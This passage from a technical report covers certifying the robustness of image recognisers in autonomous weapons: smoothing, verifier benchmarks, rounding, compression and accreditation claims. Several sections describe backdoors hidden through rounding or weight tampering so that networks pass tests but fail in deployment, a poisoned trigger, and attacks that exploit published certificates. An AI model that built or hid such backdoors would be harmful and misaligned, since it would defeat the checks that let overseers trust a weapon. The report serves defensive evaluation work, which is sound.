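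| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 | 420 | 14 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 | 145 | 5 |

These timings are for CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels, and the work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion. On that assumption, the fastest combination in the table falls to about two votes per frame, so the weapon would abstain on every frame. A computer would have to be about 250 times as fast as the Jetson to supply 500 votes per frame, even with only one vehicle in view.

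A diffusion denoiser reduces the number of votes further, because every noisy copy has to pass through the denoiser as well as the recogniser. If the denoiser needs ten times as much computation as the recogniser, the computation that allowed 36 votes allows only three. Lei and colleagues' single network needs no separate denoiser, which makes it more attractive for a weapon than its certified accuracy alone suggests.

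The weapon could label each vehicle once instead of in every frame, then follow it with an ordinary tracker, which would allow a second or more for the votes. The software must take all the votes for a label from noisy copies of one frame, because the theorem gives no radius for votes pooled across successive frames.

An opponent can influence how much computation masking defences need. When all of PatchCleanser's 36 masked copies of a frame receive the same label, the software stops, so video at 30 frames a second requires 1,080 passes a second. Each copy that disagrees with the majority can require another 36 passes in a second round, up to 1,296 for one frame. A patch designed to produce disagreement could therefore slow the weapon even if it never produces a wrong label. Developers should size the onboard computer for the largest number of passes, because the proof assumes that the software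 completes the second round.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

Verifiers compete every year on standard problems, and the 2026 results are a good guide to what a programme could expect. Ladner and colleagues describe 3,373 scored cases in the main track, each consisting of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. Most tools, including the winner, ran on a cloud computer with one 24-gigabyte GPU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases, or 94 per cent. It proved the claim in 1,982 and reported a counterexample in the other 1,182.

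The overall share makes the technology look more capable than it is, because nearly a third of the cases come from a benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those cases. Its results on individual benchmarks are more informative. The table gives the average time limit where the limit varies within a benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
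|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
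| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying very small networks has become routine. When researchers first checked the collision-avoidance networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases in under two minutes each.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook uses a network of 10,000 neurons as its example. Ladner and colleagues report 18 proofs for VGG16, an image classifier with about 13.6 million neurons, so 10,000 neurons is no longer the limit on size. But the proofs cover changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, and they don't state how much each value may change. A verifier can prove almost anything about a sufficiently small change, so these proofs don't show that VGG16 withstands an opponent.

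The transformer results are a better indication of the gap. ViT-B/16, the recogniser that Lin and colleagues use on ImageNet, has about 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the transformers in the competition. Even on those small networks, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 cases unsettled. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases that simple linear bounds could prove, so the verifier would leave a smaller share unsettled on a fresh set of images. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 cases. However, the designers had also removed images with known successful attacks, so this benchmark could do little to expose a tool that wrongly declares a network safe. The judges penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

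The benchmark closest to what a weapon does tests object detection. The detector receives images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The verifier must prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN did so in 66 of 72 cases, with an average time limit of five minutes per case.

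Certifiably trained networks are easier to verify, but verifying them can still take a lot of computation. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six of them and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs. Those runs alone took about 830 hours, as long as the whole smoothing campaign in the earlier example, even though the images were no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

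Time limits also distort certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, Kaulen's standard network had 66.0 per cent certified accuracy and a wider version had 60.3 per cent. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of images for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. With unlimited time, the wider network might have had the higher certified accuracy. When an authority receives a certified accuracy from a complete verifier, it should therefore also ask for the time limit and the share of images left unsettled.

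Checking one verifier with another is becoming easier. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, using an AI coding assistant to write the software. It settled 3,108 cases without a penalty. The strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, received one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples meant to catch unsound tools, so even its proofs are worth checking with different software.

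### Shortcuts for smoothing

According to Park and colleagues, smoothing takes a lot of computation because the tester estimates the vote share from scratch for every image. Researchers have tried using fewer votes, predicting their outcome, and replacing them with a calculation.

The safest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer copies. Seferis and colleagues derive how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of copies, and conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer are enough with minimal loss. The guarantee still holds because the tester counts real votes and applies the Clopper-Pearson limit as before, but the certified radius shrinks.

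The certified radius shrinks as the tester uses fewer copies. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90 per cent of the votes for "tank", it is 0.63 with 100,000 copies, 0.61 with 10,000, 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.38 with 100. Using a hundredth of the copies therefore reduces this image's radius by about an eighth, and using a thousandth reduces it by two-fifths. Fewer copies also limit the largest radius the tester can certify, which is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies. Reducing the number of copies helps most when the model is slow. If a vision-language model takes one second to answer, 100,000 copies take 28 hours for one image, while 1,000 take 17 minutes.

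The tester can also adapt the number of copies to the image. Lin and colleagues found that one of Voráček's procedures, which stops as soon as the votes are conclusive, took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 for ordinary smoothing. Certified accuracy at radius 1 was 34.2 per cent, compared with 34.6. Park and colleagues found much smaller savings on CIFAR-10, using rules they had set conservatively to lose very little radius. Out of a maximum of 10,000 copies, a stopping rule inspired by Voráček used 7,281 on average, and a rule following earlier work by Seferis and colleagues used 5,883. These methods also keep the guarantee, provided that the tester accounts for every check of the votes.

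Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, replaces 10,000 passes with one pass through a network that predicts the vote shares. Its certified accuracy at radius 0 stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing on four sets of small images. But the main results are at 75 per cent confidence, so up to one radius in four may be too large, compared with one in 1,000 in ordinary practice. The strictest level the researchers list for further tests is 99 per cent. To reach 99.9 per cent with half the permitted error assigned to calibration, a developer would need at least 1,999 calibration images. With exactly that many, the safety margin would equal the predictor's worst overestimate among them, which could leave few images with any certified radius.

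The predictor also requires a lot of computation up front, because the developer has to collect real votes on the training images. RRISE uses less total computation than ordinary smoothing after 50,000 to 100,000 images, and less than the adaptive rules after about 200,000. At 30 frames a second, the weapon would process 100,000 images in less than an hour. A campaign of 20,000 frames with 10,000 copies each would end before RRISE saved any computation. RRISE therefore saves computation mainly in the field, where the opponent chooses the images and the calibration guarantee no longer holds.

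Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, cut the time per image from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet and from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10. On the Jetson and the Raspberry Pi it took 0.9 to 2.8 seconds per small image, which is still at least 27 video frames. The result is better treated as an estimate than as the formal guarantee Lin and colleagues describe. Their theorem bounds the error of the last step, which replaces one probability distribution with another, but only when the network's outputs vary little under noise. It doesn't bound the error of treating the recogniser as a linear function.

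The comparison in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggests that this error can be very large. For networks trained only on clean images, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the paper reports certified accuracy at radius 0 of 85.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 per cent on ImageNet, against 8.4 and 0.4 per cent for ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing counts the votes directly, and with 100,000 copies of each image its sampling error is tiny. If both methods used the same networks, few of these images have a majority of votes for the correct label, so most of the Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certificates are false for the smoothed classifier. Checking such certificates against ordinary votes takes about seven GPU-hours for 500 images with 100,000 copies each.

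## Whether a certificate still holds in the fielded system

Developers compute certificates on a test bench, where every photograph has a known label and the network runs on a workstation. A fielded weapon has no true labels, and it usually runs a compressed version of the network on a small onboard computer. Either difference can make a certificate weaker evidence in the field, even if every proof in the submission is correct.

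### Certified answers can be wrong

Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, but a radius that the software computes for a live frame guarantees only that nearby frames get the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates therefore provide much less security than the word "guarantee" suggests. Suppose the weapon labels a frame "tank" with a radius of 0.6. The frame may show a tank, a truck that the recogniser has mislabelled, or a bus whose image an opponent has already altered. In the last case, the nearest frame with a different label could be the unaltered picture of the bus, and the radius would then indicate how far the altered frame is from a correctly labelled one.

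An extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label to 75 per cent of the noisy copies of any image. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothing theorem gives it a valid certified radius of 0.34 on every image, including pictures of empty sky. Low certified accuracy on a labelled test set would reveal the problem, but a single live frame would not.

Altered images tend to lie near a boundary between labels, so an unusually small radius might be a warning. Cullen and colleagues consider this a rule of thumb without theoretical support, and think the only reliable signal is the absence of a certificate. Even that signal fails if the opponent alters the frame slightly more than necessary, so that the wrong label also gets a positive radius.

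### What a live certificate still guarantees

Distance is symmetric, which gives defenders of certificates a good reply. Let $x'$ be the frame that the camera recorded and $x$ the frame it would have recorded without the opponent's change. If the change is smaller than the certified radius around $x'$, then $x$ lies inside the certified region, and

$$\|x' - x\|_2 < r(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(x) = g(x')$$

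Even if the label is wrong, the unaltered frame would have received the same one, so the opponent's change did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept this and object only that it does not make the label correct.

A programme could turn this into an engagement rule under which the weapon fires only if the live frame has a certified radius above 0.5. If the opponent cannot make a change larger than 0.5, the weapon would also have mistaken any bus it fires on for a tank without interference. So if the recogniser labels 1 per cent of unaltered buses "tank", the opponent cannot raise the share of buses that the weapon fires on above 1 per cent, apart from the small chance of a false certificate.

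The rule also makes the weapon hold fire more often. A change of size 0.5 can reduce a frame's radius by up to 0.5, so the weapon is sure to recognise an altered tank only if the unaltered frame has a radius above 1. In Lei and colleagues' ImageNet results, certified accuracy is about 13 percentage points lower at a radius of 1 than at 0.5.

The weakness of the reply is that it assumes a limit on how much the opponent changes the frame, and the weapon cannot check this because it never sees the unaltered frame. The limit is plausible for an intruder who slightly alters a video link, but implausible for new paint, which changes the image by far more than the usual certified radii. A masking certificate supports the same argument for a patch no larger than the assumed size.

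### Certificates as information for an attacker

Publishing certificates can make a model easier to attack. An attacker who knows the radius knows how large a change must be before it could work, which shortens the search. Once a change has worked, the attacker can use the radius around the altered image to see how much smaller the change can be made. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses certificates in this way. It found the smallest successful change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10 per cent smaller.

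They recommend treating radii and vote shares as highly confidential. An accreditation authority could do this easily, since it can discuss certified accuracy without releasing the radius of each image. But an opponent who captured a weapon could compute the radii by running noisy copies of images through the recogniser, just as a government evaluator would. An enemy altering a target with paint would also gain little from a change that is a tenth smaller. Testers can use the same attack to find out how much the certificates understate the true distance to the nearest wrong label.

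### Rounding errors

Rounding affects the network's own arithmetic as well as the noise in smoothing. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0 instead of 1. The answer is 1 in the 64-bit format, or in the 32-bit format if the computer does the subtraction first. A network adds up millions of numbers, so the function that runs on the weapon differs slightly from the one in the proof, by an amount that depends on the number format and the order of the additions.

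Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for certificates that rounding makes false. For each image of a handwritten digit, they found a change just large enough to alter the network's label, then tested whether a verifier would certify that no change of that size could alter it. A sound verifier would never issue such a certificate. β-CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for an ordinary network.

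These figures don't show how often everyday certificates fail, because the test placed every image at the exact limit of where its certificate holds. The researchers also measured the size of the changes in ordinary computer arithmetic, which can round it down. When they required the true size to be within the radius, their highest success rate on simple linear classifiers of digits fell from 23 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

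Rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, so subtracting a small safety margin from each radius would not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues describe a linear classifier whose radius is still too large after 0.1 is subtracted. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In their tests on random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

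Rounding seems to matter mainly when someone is trying to exploit it. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested certificates for three networks that have a built-in sensitivity limit. For honestly trained networks in the 32-bit format, the false certificates had radii of at most 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these networks, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

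Murray then altered the weights. Each altered network adds a very large constant to its internal values and subtracts the constant's effect before the output. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, so the certificates do not change. In 32-bit arithmetic they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than usual. The altered digit network was 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 per cent before, and still had certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these were false. On the two other data sets, at least 204 certificates (2.5 per cent) and 370 certificates (7.9 per cent) were false.

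### Networks that behave differently on the test bench

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that rounding can hide a backdoor. They added a few neurons to a digit recogniser that perform sums like the one above and scramble the labels if the result matches certain computing conditions. One such network recognised 98.11 per cent of digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scrambled the labels depending on the order of additions. The table shows its accuracy in per cent in two neural-network libraries, PyTorch and Flux, with identical weights throughout.

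| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11 | 98.11 |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11 | 0.11 |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11 | 98.11 |

A test bench usually processes images in batches on a GPU, while a weapon processes each frame as it arrives. In this table, that difference alone could make a nearly perfect recogniser useless.

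Szász and colleagues tested their networks with eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All the verifiers detected the backdoor in the table. None detected the backdoor that responds to 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, or the hardest of the three that respond to the order of additions. The verifiers correctly bounded the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the weapon runs it in rounded arithmetic.

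The researchers see two solutions. The verifier can use the same number format and order of operations as the deployed software, provided that these never vary. Alternatively, the network can use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. A weapon programme can do this more easily than most software companies because it chooses the processor, library and batch size and can freeze them.

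Murray offers a third option for small networks, which is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the certified region and require a correspondingly larger lead. This check takes milliseconds per image, and it rejected every certificate his search had shown to be false. It reduced certified accuracy noticeably only on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The method currently works only for networks without convolutional layers. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but nobody has verified the certifier's code.

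### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Smoothing certificates are computed from votes counted over runs of a program. If the tester counts the votes on the weapon's computer, with its software and batch size, the result already includes rounding inside the network. A certificate from votes counted on a workstation applies to a different program, whose rounding may differ.

The traces that rounding leaves in the noisy images remain a separate weakness. Voráček and Hein prove that a classifier can use these traces to achieve 100 per cent certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has a neighbour with a different label within a distance of 1. If this classifier handles only inputs near the known test images and an ordinary network handles everything else, routine trials will not reveal the fraud.

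Voráček and Hein's remedy is to draw the rounded noise directly, which replaces the false radius in their simplest example with a correct one of 0.6. This is particularly important on small onboard computers, because many of them use a 16-bit format with rounding errors of about 0.0001, roughly 10,000 times larger than in the 32-bit format.

### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Developers have trouble noticing this on difficult cases, where no other tool can prove the claim or find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides difficult cases with known answers. It contains 26 small networks trained with 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs that change the label but that strong attacks fail to find. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these cases, the proof is false.

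The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. On one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small block of values with its mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all nine false claims as proven in one of their modes. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, reported 19 of 20 false claims about small transformers as proven. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

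The researchers traced the pooling errors to a software library that assumed the blocks never overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use this library, so an authority that had checked one against the other would have gotten the same false proof from both. A second verifier is useful only if it computes its bounds with different code.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark in which every claim the verifiers are asked to check is false. An evaluator can do the same for a particular weapon by training small networks with the recogniser's types of layer, planting counterexamples and running the developer's verifier on them. This test takes little effort, but passing it does not prove that the verifier is free of bugs.

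Verifying the weapon's actual code would avoid the gap between the network and its software, but current tools cannot do this reliably. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

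Number-conversion errors in an air-defence missile have already contributed to the deaths of military personnel. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, leaves out most details of how the software does its arithmetic, so an authority that receives only an ONNX file cannot tell which program the weapon will run.

### Quantisation and compression

Manual 5000.101 tells testers to consider quantisation and compression, which developers use to fit a network onto a small computer. Quantisation stores weights and intermediate results in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. Other forms of compression remove weights or whole neurons. These changes produce a new function, so certificates for the original network no longer apply unless the developer can show how far the two functions differ.

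The network worked by hand in the discussion of deterministic verification illustrates the risk. Its output was 2 and could not fall below 1.8 under the permitted changes. The system reported "target" above 1.7. Suppose compression turns every first-layer weight of 1 into 0.94, and every −1 into −0.94. The output for the unaltered input is now 1.88, so an ordinary test still gives the right answer. But an opponent can push the output down to 1.69, so the certified decision is no longer safe.

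A developer can extend a deterministic certificate to the compressed network by proving that compression changes no label's score by more than some amount $\tau$ anywhere in the region. Since one label's score can fall by $\tau$ while another's rises by $\tau$, the certificate still holds if the top label's proven lead was greater than $2\tau$. Comparing the two networks on test images does not establish $\tau$, because the largest difference may occur at an input the tester did not try.

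The alternative is to verify the compressed network directly. Jin and colleagues note that verifiers designed for floating-point networks may not work for quantised ones, so the developer needs a tool that models the integer arithmetic.

With smoothing, the tester repeats the votes using the compressed network, ideally on the weapon's own computer. The procedure is otherwise the same, but it requires a new campaign. In 2021, Haowen Lin and colleagues published a version of smoothing that uses only integer arithmetic. According to Voráček and Hein, this version avoids floating-point errors in the network but does not cover transformers, and its certificates are approximate because they still derive from continuous Gaussian noise.

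### Preprocessing and sensors

Software usually crops, resizes and adjusts a camera frame before the recogniser receives it. A certificate computed on the processed image covers changes made after these steps, but the opponent's changes come before them. Suppose the software stretches the contrast of a dull frame so that values from 0.4 to 0.6 fill the whole range from 0 to 1. This multiplies every difference by 5, so a certified radius of 0.5 on the processed image covers changes of only 0.1 on the original.

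Processing steps that adapt to each frame are more dangerous. If the software sets the contrast stretch from the darkest and brightest values in the frame, one bright glint can change every pixel. Suppose a single pixel rises from 0.5 to 1 in all three colours, an ℓ2 change of 0.87. The software now stretches the range 0.4 to 1 instead of 0.4 to 0.6, so a value of 0.5 elsewhere in the frame comes out as 0.17 instead of 0.5. If most of the 150,528 values are near 0.5, the processed image changes by about 129 in ℓ2 norm, far beyond any certified radius.

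Smoothing can include such steps if the software adds the noise to the original frame and runs every noisy copy through the entire chain. Voráček and Hein do this with rounding, which they treat as part of the classifier. The radius then applies to the frame as the camera delivers it, though it will be small for a dull frame because such a frame tolerates little noise. A deterministic verifier can include resizing, because each new pixel is a fixed weighted average of old ones. Adaptive contrast is harder because it divides by a number that depends on the frame. Cropping needs a separate guarantee for the detector's box, as it does with patch certificates.

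The camera's electronics affect the image before it is recorded. Automatic exposure, for example, can darken a vehicle because a bright light appears elsewhere in the scene. The certificate still holds for changes to the recorded frame, but a small change to the scene may cause a large change to that frame. An accrediting authority would have to measure, with the actual camera, how changes to the scene affect the frame.

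If the camera is replaced, the certificates for the old photographs remain true, because neither the photographs nor the network has changed. But the certified accuracy no longer applies to the fielded weapon, because the old photographs no longer represent what it sees. The same is true if the video compression changes. After either change, the developer has to certify a new set of frames.

### Tracking and fusion

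A weapon seldom decides from one frame. If it counts labels over several frames, single-frame certificates still limit how many labels an opponent can change. Suppose the weapon fires only if the recogniser labels at least 6 of 10 frames "tank". If the recogniser labels a bus correctly in 5 frames, each with a certified radius larger than the opponent's change, the opponent can turn at most the other 5 labels into "tank", and the weapon holds fire. The calculation assumes the opponent succeeds in every uncertified frame, so errors in different frames don't have to be independent.

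Many trackers average scores instead of counting labels. A certificate that covers only the label does not bound the score, but smoothing also bounds the vote shares. A tracker can use these bounds to calculate the worst average the opponent could produce.

Memory inside the recogniser causes a more basic problem. Voráček and Hein point out that smoothing requires that the base classifier's output not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. They give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards, where any test with 100,000 noisy copies would certify the first label. A network that keeps a running average of brightness, or carries information from one frame to the next, also violates this requirement, so its single-frame certificates no longer hold. The developer could restore the guarantee by treating a fixed sequence of frames as one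 large input and resetting the memory before each noisy copy.

Fusion with radar or infrared adds inputs that the opponent may also change. A certificate for the camera image assumes that the other readings stay the same, so it does not cover a patch combined with a radar decoy. If a separate recogniser processes each sensor and the weapon fires only when all of them report "tank", a certificate for any one of them is enough to prevent a false target. For example, if the camera's label "bus" cannot change, deceiving the radar cannot make the weapon fire on the bus. The same rule makes it easier to hide a real tank, because the opponent needs to deceive only one sensor.

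### Retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so every certificate lapses, even if test accuracy is unchanged. The margin argument for compression could in principle preserve a certificate after a slight adjustment to the weights, but retraining on new data usually changes the scores too much. Networks with a built-in sensitivity limit take the least computation to recertify, because the developer only has to recompute the limit from the new weights and run each test image once.

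Choosing between versions by their scores on the same test images also inflates certified accuracy. If a developer retrains a recogniser ten times and keeps the version with the highest certified accuracy on the same 500 images, part of its higher score is luck. Each certificate is still valid, but the percentage overstates the version's certified accuracy on new images. Testers who withhold the images from the developer, as Manual 5000.101 requires, can still reveal information about them by reporting a score after each version. They can avoid an inflated score by certifying the final version on images they have not used before.

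## What a certificate can support in an accreditation decision

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a recogniser's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both figures for networks with a built-in sensitivity limit. The gap between them is an accreditation authority's remaining uncertainty about robust accuracy, but only if both figures are for the same network, test data and allowed perturbations.

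### Conditions for comparing the two limits

The developer and the testers have to use the same classifier, images, distance measure and counting method. Published comparisons often don't do this. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that detects intrusions in computer networks. It reports certified accuracy as a share of all test inputs, counting wrong labels and abstentions as failures. It reports accuracy under attack as a share of only the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which gives a higher figure than a share of all inputs would.

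The attacks in that study had an ℓ∞ limit, while the certificates cover an ℓ2 ball with the same numerical radius, which is a far smaller region. An attack can therefore succeed with a change that no certificate covers, so accuracy under attack is not an upper limit for the ℓ2 ball and could fall below certified accuracy without any certificate being false. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and treat the comparison as a consistency check. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also compares certified ℓ2 accuracy with accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and attributes part of the gap at large sizes to the difference in distance measures.

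Using too few noisy copies also widens the gap. In the intrusion study, which used only 200 copies per input, the gap reached 30 percentage points on one data set. With 200 copies, an input needs about 92 per cent of the votes to get a certified radius of $\sigma$, compared with 84 per cent if copies were unlimited.

Any attack gives a valid upper limit on robust accuracy, but a weak attack may give one little better than ordinary accuracy, which is already an upper limit. The intrusion study tested its smoothed classifier with attacks designed on a different model, which is a weak test. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) warns that even AutoAttack, the standard suite, may substantially underestimate the true error rate. For a smoothed classifier, testers should direct the attack at the majority vote by averaging the network's response over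 many noisy copies before each step, because an attack on the base classifier alone may change few votes.

Testers should also compare the certified and attack results frame by frame. *Enhancing Certified Robustness* reports that accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than certified accuracy for every size of change, and cites this as a sign that its certificates are correct. But totals can hide errors. If 610 of 1,000 frames have certificates and 740 survive attack, the totals are in the right order even if the attack fooled 50 of the certified frames. If an attack fools a certified frame with a change inside the certified radius, the certificate is false. With smoothing, an occasional failure may come from an unlucky draw of noise, but several point to a fault in the software.

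### An invented case and the claim it supports

In this invented example, a drone carries a classifier that labels vehicles, and the drone may fire only at tanks. Government testers hold 1,000 frames that the developer has never seen, each from a separate encounter. Of these, 700 show tanks and 300 show other vehicles, including 20 buses. The developer uses a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ and certifies it with 100,000 noisy copies per frame.

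| Result on 1,000 withheld frames | Frames | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no attack | 850 | 85% |
| Correct label after the best attack found, ℓ2 size up to 0.5 | 740 | 74% |
| Correct label and certified radius of at least 0.5 | 610 | 61% |

Between 61 and 74 per cent of these frames withstand every permitted change. The uncertainty comes from 130 frames that no attack has broken and no proof covers. More noisy copies would hardly help, because a radius of 0.5 requires at least 84.1 per cent of the votes. A frame with 80 per cent of the votes has a radius of 0.42, however many copies the developer draws. To narrow the range, the testers need stronger attacks on those 130 frames, or the developer needs a recogniser that copes better with noise.

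If the tester had counted as the intrusion study did, accuracy under attack would be 740 out of 850, or 87 per cent. The gap would look like 26 points instead of 13.

For future frames, each limit has a sampling margin of about 3 points. Suppose that the developer also set the chance of a false certificate at 0.00001 per frame, or at most 1 per cent for all 1,000 together. The evidence then supports this claim:

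> For frames from the same source as the withheld set, the label that wins this classifier's vote is correct at least about 58 per cent of the time, even if an opponent makes any change to the recorded frame with an ℓ2 size below 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Attacks within this limit show that the true worst-case share is no higher than about 77 per cent.

The lower limit holds with about 96 per cent confidence, allowing for both false certificates and the choice of frames. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels shifts each colour value by a third of a grey level.

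A certificate's claim is a small part of what an accrediting authority has to decide. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a team drawn largely from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, proposes organising approvals around assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. The main claim is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A certificate could be evidence for one supporting claim in that argument.

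### Three broader claims that fail

The certified accuracy of 58 per cent applies to the mixture of frames that the testers collected, and does not show that the recogniser is at least 58 per cent accurate in all conditions. Only 20 of the 1,000 frames show buses, so losing the certificates for every bus would lower certified accuracy by at most 2 points. A test set that matched the battlefield perfectly would have the same problem. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that many military systems must work on very rare events, for which representative data are insufficient and may even be counterproductive. The authority therefore needs evidence for the most important conditions, which here means several hundred frames of buses instead of 20.

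Attacks inside the stated limit have already fooled the recogniser on 110 frames, and 39 per cent of frames have no certificate at 0.5, so the evidence does not support a claim that no attack can fool it. The certified claim also does not cover changes larger than the limit, which leaves room for a hidden trigger. Suppose someone tampers with the training data so that the recogniser labels any vehicle with a yellow square on its roof "bus". The square changes the image by far more than 0.5, so the recogniser can have a large and valid certified radius around every ordinary photograph of a tank and still label a tank with the square "bus".

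A certificate for the recogniser does not show that the whole weapon is robust, because the drone also has to find the vehicle, follow it and decide whether to fire. Suppose that the developer certifies the detector on 70 per cent of the frames and the recogniser on 61 per cent. If the frames without certificates don't overlap, both certificates hold on only $70 + 61 - 100 = 31$ per cent. To measure the actual overlap, the developer has to test both parts on the same frames against the same threat model. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a system can pass several separate reviews and still be unsafe as a whole. A security team may look only for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks the mechanical parts, and neither asks what a deceptive patch would make the machine do.

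The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A certificate gives neither the probability that an enemy will attack nor an estimate of the harm if the attack works, so the accrediting authority has to get both from other sources.

### Counting abstentions by what the weapon does

Counting every abstention as an error is a sensible convention for comparing classifiers. For a weapon that holds fire when it abstains, however, an abstention is a mistake only if the frame shows a tank. An authority should therefore ask what the weapon does after each answer, and replace certified accuracy with two separate figures:

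- **Guaranteed engagement:** the share of tank frames on which the weapon will still recognise a tank after any permitted change.
- **Guaranteed restraint:** the share of other frames on which no permitted change can make the weapon fire.

Smoothing can supply both if the weapon fires only when "tank" wins a statistically clear majority of the votes. In the invented case, a frame counts towards guaranteed restraint if "tank" has less than 15.9 per cent of the votes, because a change of size 0.5 cannot then raise its share to one half. The recogniser does not need to identify the vehicle. If a bus gets 45 per cent of its votes for "bus", 45 for "truck" and 10 for "tank", the classifier has no certified label for it, but an opponent's change of that size can raise the "tank" share to no more than 39 per cent, so the weapon does not fire.

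Guaranteeing engagement requires a stricter test than an ordinary certificate, because the test must also rule out forced abstention. A tank frame needs 89.5 per cent of the votes at the start to keep at least 60 per cent after a change of 0.5, whereas the certificate alone requires 84.1 per cent.

The table compares the invented recogniser, A, with an invented rival, B. The cost is the number of tanks the weapon might miss plus the number of other vehicles it might fire on, with each wrongful firing weighted by how much worse it is than a missed tank.

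| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 61% | 70% |
| Tanks without guaranteed engagement, of 700 | 310 | 210 |
| Other vehicles without guaranteed restraint, of 300 | 30 | 70 |
| Worst-case cost if a wrongful firing counts the same as a miss | 340 | 280 |
| Worst-case cost if it counts ten times as much | 610 | 910 |

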